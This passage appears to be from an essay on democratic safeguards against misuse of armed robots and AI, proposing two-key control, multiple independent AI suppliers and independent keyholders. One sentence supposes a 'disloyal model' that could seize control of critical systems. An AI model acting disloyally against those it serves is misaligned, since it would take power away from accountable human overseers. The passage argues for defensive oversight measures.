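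Shared control has a better record. The American military requires two people to act together to launch a nuclear missile from a silo. A legislature could demand the same for changing the instructions of armed robots or deploying them inside the country. Davidson and his colleagues also recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, so that one disloyal model can't control all of them, and that AI companies share their strongest systems with several parties. A legislature could enact some of these rules by adding a clause to a military budget. Armies still rely mostly on people, so the rules could be in force before armies depend on machines.

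The arrangement fails if the same person appoints both keyholders. In most democracies the head of government chooses the defense minister and can dismiss senior officers, so at least one key would have to belong to someone the head of government can't remove, such as a judge or a committee of parliament with opposition members. Governments will resist this because it slows them down in an emergency. Requiring the second key only for using armed machines against people inside the country would meet part of that objection.
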